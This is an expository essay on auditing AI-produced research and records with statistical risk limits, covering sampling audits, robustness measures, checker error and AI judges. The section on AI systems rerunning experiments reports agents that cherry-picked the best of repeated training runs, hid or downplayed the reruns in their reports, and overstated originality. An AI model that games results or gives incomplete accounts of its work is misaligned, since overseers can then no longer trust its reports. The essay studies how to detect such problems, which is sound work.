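Here I_t is the transaction drawn, and q_t(I_t) was the probability of drawing it. Dividing by q_t keeps the bets fair when some transactions are more likely to be drawn than others. The auditor rules out every m whose stake reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true error, and stops when the remaining range is narrower than a chosen width, ε. With δ and ε both at 5%, the final range is at most five percentage points wide and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true error.

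The sampling rule affects how large the bets can be. To show that the total error is small, the gambler bets against high values of m and loses money when Z_t is large. If the auditor draws the first invoice with probability proportional to its value, Z_1 cannot exceed 1. If every invoice is equally likely to be drawn, a completely false $100,000 invoice gives a Z_1 of 10, so the gambler has to bet far less to be sure of keeping a positive stake.

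### Using predictions without trusting them

The ideal rule would draw each transaction in proportion to π(i)f(i), its contribution to the total error. Nobody knows f(i) in advance, but the auditor can use the AI system's prediction, S(i), instead. Drawing in proportion to π(i)S(i) works well when the auditor knows that every prediction is close to the truth, for example within 10%. Without that knowledge it is a poor choice, because the auditor must allow for the worst possible error in each prediction, which makes the bets small, and because a transaction with a predicted error of zero would never be sampled.

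Shekhar and colleagues describe a safer way to use doubtful predictions. The auditor draws transactions in proportion to value and uses the predictions only to correct for chance variation in which transactions are drawn. Suppose the average predicted error under the sampling rule is 4%, and the auditor draws a transaction with a predicted error of 10%. This draw probably makes the accounts look worse than they are, so the auditor subtracts part of the six-point difference from Z_t. The method estimates how much to subtract using the earlier draws. If the predictions have been only weakly correlated with the errors found so far, it subtracts almost nothing.

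These corrections average zero, however bad the predictions are, because the auditor measures each prediction against the average prediction for that draw. The bets therefore remain fair and the range keeps its 95% guarantee, though poor predictions can make the audit longer.

Shekhar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated accounts that mixed large and small transactions, with ε and δ both at 5%. In 500 trials of each case, the basic method with equal-chance sampling had to check every transaction. Sampling by value stopped earlier, and sampling by value and predicted error stopped even earlier when every prediction was within 10% of the truth. When the predictions were less reliable, the correction saved more work if they followed the real errors more closely.

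They also treated prices from a set of 21,616 house sales in King County, Washington, as entries in a company's accounts. Predictions saved more checks when their correlation with the errors was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. But the researchers had generated the errors with a statistical model, so although the experiment shows that the method can exploit good predictions, it doesn't show that AI systems can make such predictions for real accounts.

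The main method also differs from an election audit in that it measures the total error instead of testing an announced result. An appendix describes a version that tests the claim that the error is at most ε, but this version stops early only to reject the claim, so it has a small chance of rejecting sound accounts. An election-style audit would stop early only to accept the claim, when the whole range lay below ε, and would otherwise check everything.

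A reviewer checking a meta-analysis of medical studies could weight each study by its influence on the final estimate and use the AI system's own doubts about its labels as the predictions. If the system were overconfident, the review would take longer, but the guarantee would be no weaker.

### How much data a finding can lose

Most research findings are estimates from a statistical model, such as the effect of a loan program on household profits, and their margin is less obvious than a majority's. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change the conclusion, for example by turning a gain into a loss or making a significant result insignificant.

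Trying every subset is impractical. There are about a billion ways to remove four people from a study of 400, and rerunning a one-second analysis for each would take more than 33 years. Their method instead calculates an influence score for each data point, which is roughly how much the estimate would change without it. It then removes points one at a time, starting with those that most favor the conclusion, until the predicted total change is large enough to alter the conclusion. The researcher then reruns the analysis without those points to see whether the conclusion really changes.

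One example from Broderick and colleagues is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to loans reduced household business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, which was not a significant effect. Removing one particular household changes the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15, fewer than one in 1,000, changes it to a significant gain of $7.03. In a trial of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reverses the sign of the program's estimated effect on certain health outcomes. Other results they examined hold after 5% or even 10% of the data is removed.

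The problem also occurs in biology. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) applied the method to a comparison of gene activity in healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. Dropping less than 1% of the cells changed the results for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell changed the results for hundreds. Biologists often summarize such data as a list of the ten most affected groups of genes, and dropping one cell could change two or three of the entries.

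A larger study does not necessarily help. Broderick and colleagues show that removing a share α of the data is enough to change the conclusion, according to their approximation, when:

Δ/σ ≤ T_α

Δ is the change that would overturn the conclusion, σ measures how noisy the data are, and T_α depends mainly on α. For data that follow a bell curve, T_α is about 0.027 when α is 1%. Suppose a trial of a million people finds an average gain of 0.02 standard deviations. That is 20 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But because 0.02 is less than 0.027, removing the 10,000 people with the largest gains turns the average into a loss. A larger trial with the same average gain would have a smaller standard error, but removing the 1% of people with the largest gains would still reverse the result.

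For the same reason, when a large enough study finds no significant effect, removing a small, carefully chosen share of the data can always make some effect appear significant.

One objection is that the measure assumes the worst possible loss of data. If one household had dropped out of the Mexican trial at random, the chance that it was the crucial one would have been 1 in 16,500. Another is that a result may depend on a few people because the effect really is concentrated in them. If a loan program makes one business in 1,000 very successful and leaves the rest unchanged, dropping the successful ones from the data hides a real benefit. Broderick and colleagues would treat fragile results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, but they don't recommend discarding them.

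The measure gives only an upper limit on the true margin. A rerun can confirm that removing certain points reverses the conclusion, but removing a smaller set might reverse it too. An auditor needs a lower limit, as in the Irish constituency of Meath, because overestimating the margin makes the sample too small.

### The fragility index

Clinical researchers have a simpler measure, the fragility index, for trials in which each patient either has an event, such as a death, or doesn't. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to stop being significant. By convention, researchers change outcomes from no event to an event in the group with fewer events.

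Suppose nine of 100 untreated patients die, compared with one of 100 treated patients. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more treated patient had died, the p-value would have been 0.058, so the trial has a fragility index of 1.

Even with that change, the treated group would have had only two deaths against nine, and it would take eight added deaths in all to make the groups equal. The index measures how close the result is to an arbitrary threshold, so it mostly repeats information that the p-value and the number of events already provide. Researchers also usually plan a trial to be just large enough to detect the effect they expect, because a larger one costs more and exposes more patients to the worse treatment. As a result, many sound trials will have a low index.

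The index also doesn't account for how likely the changes are. An index of 1 is a serious concern if seven treated patients left the trial and nobody knows whether they are alive, but it matters much less if a reliable death register confirms every outcome. To use the index as a margin, an auditor would first have to decide that losing statistical significance overturns the conclusion.

### Dropping data and correcting it

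The fragility index is based on changing outcomes and the dropped-data measure on removing them, so the two give different margins even for a simple count. In the 10,000-study example, a reviewer would have to remove 1,200 supporting studies to erase the majority, but would have to change only 600 labels. An auditor who assumed that it would take 1,200 wrong labels to overturn the conclusion would check about half as many studies as necessary.

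Correcting an entry can change a result far more than removing it, especially when the data are amounts of money. Removing a household takes away only its own contribution to the average. But if someone typed $100 for a household that earned $1 million, correcting the entry could raise the average substantially. Unless there is a limit on how wrong a single entry can be, one error may always be enough to overturn the conclusion.

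Some measurements have a natural limit. Suppose 1,000 patients took a drug and their blood pressure fell by five points on average. If no patient's recorded change could be wrong by more than 200 points, at least 25 records must be wrong for the true average fall to be zero. That is 2.5% of the records, so a reviewer who compares 119 random records with the original readings and finds no errors has met a 5% risk limit. Income and profits have no natural limit, so the reviewer would have to justify one from outside evidence, such as tax records.

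A reviewer can still use influence scores to decide where to start. In the Mexican trial, it would make sense to check the 15 most influential households individually and sample the others.

### Wrong conclusions from correct records

A study can also reach a false conclusion when every record in it is right. Suppose an AI system analyzes hospital records for 2,000 patients and reports that a drug helps people recover:

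| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Severe cases | 80 of 200 (40%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| All patients | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |

Overall, 80% recovered with the drug and 55% without it. But doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with mild illness, who were likely to recover anyway. Among equally ill patients, those who took the drug did worse. Severity is a confounder, a factor that affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

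The difference between the two groups looks very secure. At least 250 of the 2,000 recorded outcomes would have to be wrong for it to disappear, so 23 random checks without an error would meet a 5% risk limit. Checking all 2,000 records would also confirm the difference, because the records are correct. Only someone who asks how doctors chose the patients will find the mistake, and if the hospital didn't record severity, there may be no sign of it in the data.

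The wrong statistical model can cause the same problem. If a drug helps at moderate doses and harms at high ones, a straight line fitted to the results may be flat, which would suggest that the dose makes no difference.

Selective reporting is another way to mislead with accurate data. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses of random noise, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A paper that reports only one significant analysis can have every number right. The fault is in the manifest, which leaves out the other 19 analyses.

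### AI systems that rerun experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a method for training language models. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced it and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

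Neither method came close to the human result. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement over an existing baseline. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding gains from reruns. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nonetheless reported better scores than their methods justified, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning higher-scoring saved versions of the model. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were.

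Reporting only the best of several runs can produce a sizable gain by chance. If scores vary randomly from run to run in a bell curve, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. A reviewer who compared the reported scores with the saved results could still find that every one matched. To detect the problem, the reviewer would need to compare the reported score with the average of all the runs, using a complete log made by software that the agent couldn't alter.

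Newer models did better, partly because of prior knowledge of the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it based its method on a partial version of the human method without mentioning this. Its report could have contained accurate measurements and still given a false impression of what the agent had discovered.

### Sound experiments and unsupported conclusions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were more honest about their results but still drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked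 on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use and additional computing time. The human authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was good. The agents had run hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with their computers and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings more attractive. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each mistake before the final draft.

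The main fault was in the reasoning. In the second project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". In the first project, the agent had studied five personality traits that seemed hand-picked. A reviewer who reran a random sample of either paper's experiments would probably have confirmed the reported numbers, because the flaws were in the choice of experiments and what the agent inferred from them.

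AI reviewers noticed many of these flaws. One pointed out that failure with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that nothing better existed. But the reviews mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding qualifications, even though their own review system never recommended accepting a draft. This doesn't show that AI reviewers can judge research reliably, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

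The evidence covers only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar failures, so it is less likely that a single model or program caused them. Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

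### What to sample and what to judge as a whole

A reviewer can combine random checks of a paper's records with a separate assessment of its reasoning:

| Part of the paper | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Labels, measurements and copied figures | Compare a random sample with the original records, if the result has a known margin |
| Reported experiments | Repeat a random sample, drawn from a complete log of all runs |
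| Calculations | Rerun all of them by computer |
| Sources for the main claim | Read every one |
| Choice of data, comparison group and statistical model | Assess the design as a whole |
| Wording of the conclusion | Compare it with all the evidence, including failed experiments |

The sources are usually few enough to read in full. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' two papers had 36 and 16 references. Sampling saves the most work in the first row, where there may be thousands of similar items.

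It makes sense to assess the design first. If the comparison group is wrong, the conclusion is unsupported even when the records are accurate, so there is no reason to check them. The reviewer should also settle in advance how the data will determine the conclusion. For the 10,000 studies, that means deciding what counts as support and whether a simple majority is enough. Otherwise the producer could choose the rule that gives the most attractive answer.

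Election auditors can test every assertion by sampling ballots, but a research conclusion also depends on assertions that no sample of its records can test, such as "severity did not affect who received the drug". If that assertion is false, a 5% risk limit for errors in the records does not protect against a wrong conclusion. The reviewer can report that a wrong total had at most a 5% chance of passing the audit, but cannot give a comparable figure for the conclusion as a whole.

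Expert judgment of the whole paper doesn't provide that figure either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process.

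## When the checker makes mistakes

A risk limit assumes that people read the sampled units correctly. For ballots this is nearly true by definition, because the right outcome is the one a full hand count would show, and people seldom disagree about a mark on paper. But a proof step, a function or an inference is right or wrong regardless of what the expert checking it thinks, and the expert may be unable to tell which.

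### Missed errors and larger samples

Suppose a conclusion can be wrong only if at least 6% of its units are wrong, as in the count of 10,000 studies. A checker who recognizes every error needs 49 clean draws to meet a 5% risk limit. If the checker misses 30% of errors at random, each draw has only a 4.2% chance of exposing one, so it takes 70 clean draws:

(1 − 0.06 × 0.7)^70 ≈ 4.96%

An auditor who assumed a perfect checker would stop after 49 draws and run a larger risk without knowing it:

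| Errors the checker misses | Clean draws needed | Actual risk after 49 clean draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 4.8% |
| 30% | 70 | 12% |
| 50% | 99 | 22% |
| 90% | 498 | 74% |
| All | No number is enough | 100% |

The middle rows assume the checker is equally likely to overlook any error, which is often untrue. A reviewer who doesn't know that a statistical test requires independent observations will miss every violation of that requirement. If those are the errors the producer makes, the last row applies, even if the reviewer is excellent at spotting other mistakes. If a producer keeps revising its work until the reviewer stops objecting, the last row will also tend to apply, because the revisions remove only the errors the reviewer can see.

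An auditor can allow for errors the checker cannot see if there is a known limit on how common they are. If outside evidence shows that such errors affect at most 2% of units, the conclusion can be wrong only if at least another 4% have visible errors. For a checker who catches every visible error, 74 clean draws are then enough. The Marin auditors did much the same when they assumed the worst about two unread batches.

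### Putting the checker's reliability into the test

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) offers a guarantee that accounts for the checker's mistakes. A language model defends a claim, and a person with limited time checks some of the details. In the paper's main example, the model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no clashes. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records.

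Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

With q at 94% and c at 70%, this gives the 95.8% used above. The organizer keeps a running score, like the gambler's stake in an election audit, and divides it by 0.958 after each pass. The guarantee again follows from Ville's inequality, however the model adapts its answers.

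The value of c has to hold for every answer the model might give, at any point in the conversation, not just on average. If one kind of misleading answer always fools the organizer, c is zero and a pass adds no evidence.

Checker error also makes sound work less likely to pass, because a single failed check ends the review in this protocol. An unreliable checker therefore does better with a few powerful checks than with many weak ones. If the person is 99% reliable on each check and every slip leads to a rejection, a true claim passes 49 checks only 61% of the time. Freivalds' test of a matrix product exposes a wrong answer half the time, so five trials are enough, and a correct product passes all five 95% of the time with the same checker.

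Dividing work into small steps does not guarantee that people will judge them well. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the checker in their own simulations, so they did not measure c for people.

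### False alarms

Suppose a checker raises a false alarm, meaning an objection to a sound unit, on 2% of sound units. Error-free work would then get through 49 checks without an alarm only 37% of the time, and through 70 checks only 24% of the time. The other audits would escalate even though the work had no errors.

Allowing some objections helps, but it requires a large sample. The auditor cannot rely on false alarms to expose a wrong conclusion, so the test has to distinguish a 2% rate of false alarms from the 4.2% rate of objections that real errors would cause if the checker misses 30% of them. Sampling 550 units and allowing up to 15 objections would keep the risk below 5% and pass flawless work about 91% of the time.

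Having a second reviewer check every objection takes less work. Suppose this reviewer dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 10% of the real errors. Together, the two catch 63% of errors, and 78 draws with no confirmed objection meet the 5% limit. Flawless work passes 86% of the time, and the second reviewer usually has only one or two units to read.

### How well experts and models judge research

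These calculations assume the checker's error rates are known. For the hardest judgments in research, nobody can measure those rates directly because there is no answer key, so researchers can only measure how often judges agree.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often researchers agreed on which AI safety research proposals were better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussions, the figure was 68%. The comparison was between researchers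 who had not been in the same discussion, which matters because talking to each other can make people agree without making them right.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. The uncertainty is roughly ten points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

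Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

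The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes for each proposal. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time for a person or a model to form a considered opinion. Both the researchers and the models might do better with more time.

Models do much better when an experiment can decide who was right. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems and scored the results of the experiments they designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts. So a low score on TASTE is a reason to doubt models' verdicts where experts' opinions are the only standard, not evidence that models are bad at research in general. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Across 20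 research questions, AI judges could give proposals nearly the same average scores as a human panel and still rank them differently. They were closest to the panel on clarity and less close on novelty and feasibility.

Choosing between proposals is a different task from finding a faulty step, so 60% is not an estimate of c. But suppose a checker were right 60% of the time on both sound and faulty units. It would object to 40% of units in perfect work and 41.2% in work where 6% of the units were wrong. Even an auditor who knew both rates exactly would need about 14,000 checks to tell these cases apart reliably.

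### Testing the checker with planted errors

If errors are clear enough to create on purpose, an auditor can measure how often a checker catches them by planting some in the sample. Suppose the checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors. The auditor can then be 97.5% confident that the true catch rate is at least 71%. The remaining 2.5% chance of being wrong uses half of a 5% risk limit. With the other half applied to the audit itself, the auditor needs 85 clean draws.

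The auditor should also mix in units known to be sound, since a checker can catch every planted error by objecting to everything. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because if 95% of units are sound, a checker that approves all of them is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test where eight AI models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Using a judge to estimate how often a model was right saved human work in only six of the 56 pairings of judge and model, after counting the answers people had to label to measure the judge's own errors. On a harder set of questions with images, it saved work in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate in judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

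Planted errors have to resemble the ones the producer makes. Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound units and 30% of planted errors, and then approves 87% of an AI system's work. That implies that 5% of the units are faulty, which is below the 6% that would overturn the conclusion. But if the system's real errors are subtler and the judge approves 60% of them, the same 87% implies that 10% of the units are faulty. The auditor cannot tell from the judge's verdicts which figure is right. Errors that people have found in the producer's earlier work make better test cases than invented ones, although they leave out any that everybody missed.

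### Judges that can decline to answer

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an AI judge withhold its verdict when it is unsure. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct and produces an uncertainty score. If the score is above a cutoff, the judge searches the web and tries again, and if the score is still too high, it abstains. The researchers set the cutoffs using questions with known answers, so that the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In one test with a limit of 20%, the judge could settle about 45% of cases without searching.

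That limit may look stronger than it is, because it covers all verdicts together. If 60 of 1,000 units are faulty and the judge confidently approves all 1,000, only 6% of its verdicts are wrong, so it meets a 10% limit while missing every faulty unit. An auditor needs a separate limit on how often the judge approves faulty units. The guarantee also requires the test questions to come from the same source as the real ones, which is hard to arrange for a new kind of research.

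The auditor must not drop the cases on which the judge abstains, since they may be the ones with errors. Badshah and colleagues flagged such cases for human review but did not carry out the review. If nobody can resolve a case, the auditor can count it as an error, as election auditors do with a ballot they cannot find.

### Why similar models add little

Two checkers who each miss 30% of errors independently will together miss only 9%. If both read each unit, 54 clean draws are enough to meet the 5% limit, instead of 70. But if they still miss 30% each and share a blind spot that accounts for 20% of the errors, together they miss 21%, and adding more checkers of the same kind would barely help. If the producer has the same blind spot, all of the producer's errors may fall within it.

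Agreement is therefore hard to interpret. If two models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they will be right 84% of the time when they agree. If they are copies that always give the same answer, they will still be right only 70% of the time. Models with similar training data and methods probably fall somewhere in between. Counting how often they agree does not show where, so the auditor has to compare their mistakes on questions with known answers.

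Eigner and colleagues recommend using tools that rest on different "grounds of trust", such as a formal proof and a numerical calculation. Each tool must start from the original claim, because translating another tool's code could copy a misreading of that claim. They acknowledge they are assuming that the tools tend to fail in different cases. That assumption calls for caution, because Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

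### Letting AI choose where to look

An AI system can help in an audit by pointing people to suspicious units, much as predictions guide the sampling in financial audits. People then judge those units themselves, so a system that picks units poorly wastes some of their time but cannot approve anything.

Some of the draws still have to be random. Suppose an AI system picks the 1,000 most doubtful of 10,000 units, and reviewers find that 900 of them are sound. By themselves, these checks show only that between 9% and 99% of all the units are sound, because nobody has checked the other 9,000. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence and sampling at random from every group. The models were often badly overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates, because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. With 200 checks, the estimate of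 GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received more checks, and by 4.6 when all groups received the same number.

Zhang and colleagues mix the two kinds of check within one review. Before each check, the reviewer chooses at random whether to draw a random unit or follow a suspicion, and only the random draws count toward the guarantee. If half the checks are random and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the number of clean checks needed rises from 70 to 142, but the reviewer can use the other half to pursue anything that looks wrong without weakening the guarantee.

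This arrangement removes the AI system's errors from the final verdict but leaves the human ones. The reviewer may also rely on the system's explanation of a unit. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. It is safer for reviewers to judge the unit from the original evidence before they read any model's assessment of it.

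### When reading everything does not settle the matter

An election audit can always fall back on a full hand count, but a full review of AI work is only as reliable as its reviewers. Suppose 600 of 10,000 units are wrong, just enough to overturn the conclusion, and the reviewers miss 30% of errors. If they read everything, they will find about 420 faulty units, or 4.2%, and the conclusion will appear to stand. An auditor who knows the miss rate can correct for it. But if none of the reviewers can recognize a certain kind of error, no correction is possible, and reading more units makes people more confident in the same wrong answer.

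If complete expert review cannot settle whether the conclusion is right, escalation has to end in "not accepted". Zhang and colleagues apply this rule by giving the reviewer a fixed number of checks and rejecting the claim by default if the evidence has not reached the threshold when the checks run out. The risk limit still holds, provided the reviewer is as reliable as assumed.

The rule doesn't provide the other guarantee of an election audit, that a correct outcome always stands. Suppose 1,000 pieces of AI work include 900 that are flawless and 100 with wrong conclusions, and each goes through the 78-draw audit with a second reviewer. On average, at most five wrong conclusions get through, but about 130 of the flawless pieces go unused. A much weaker reviewer, who catches only 30% of errors, needs 165 clean draws. If there is time for only 100, the audit would reject every piece of work,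 however good.

The losses will probably be greatest for unfamiliar work, where reviewers are least sure of themselves and nobody has a reliable set of past errors to test them on. Some of that work could be urgent, such as a new treatment or a repair to a safety system. People may reasonably decide to use it anyway, but they would have no stated limit on the chance that it is wrong.

A claim also must not be treated as false just because it was not accepted. Eigner and colleagues give one verdict to a claim whose meaning is still unsettled and another to a claim that a faithful attempt failed to prove, so that later readers know what is missing. The producer can supply better evidence and try again, but all the attempts must share one risk limit, as with the repaired reactor software.
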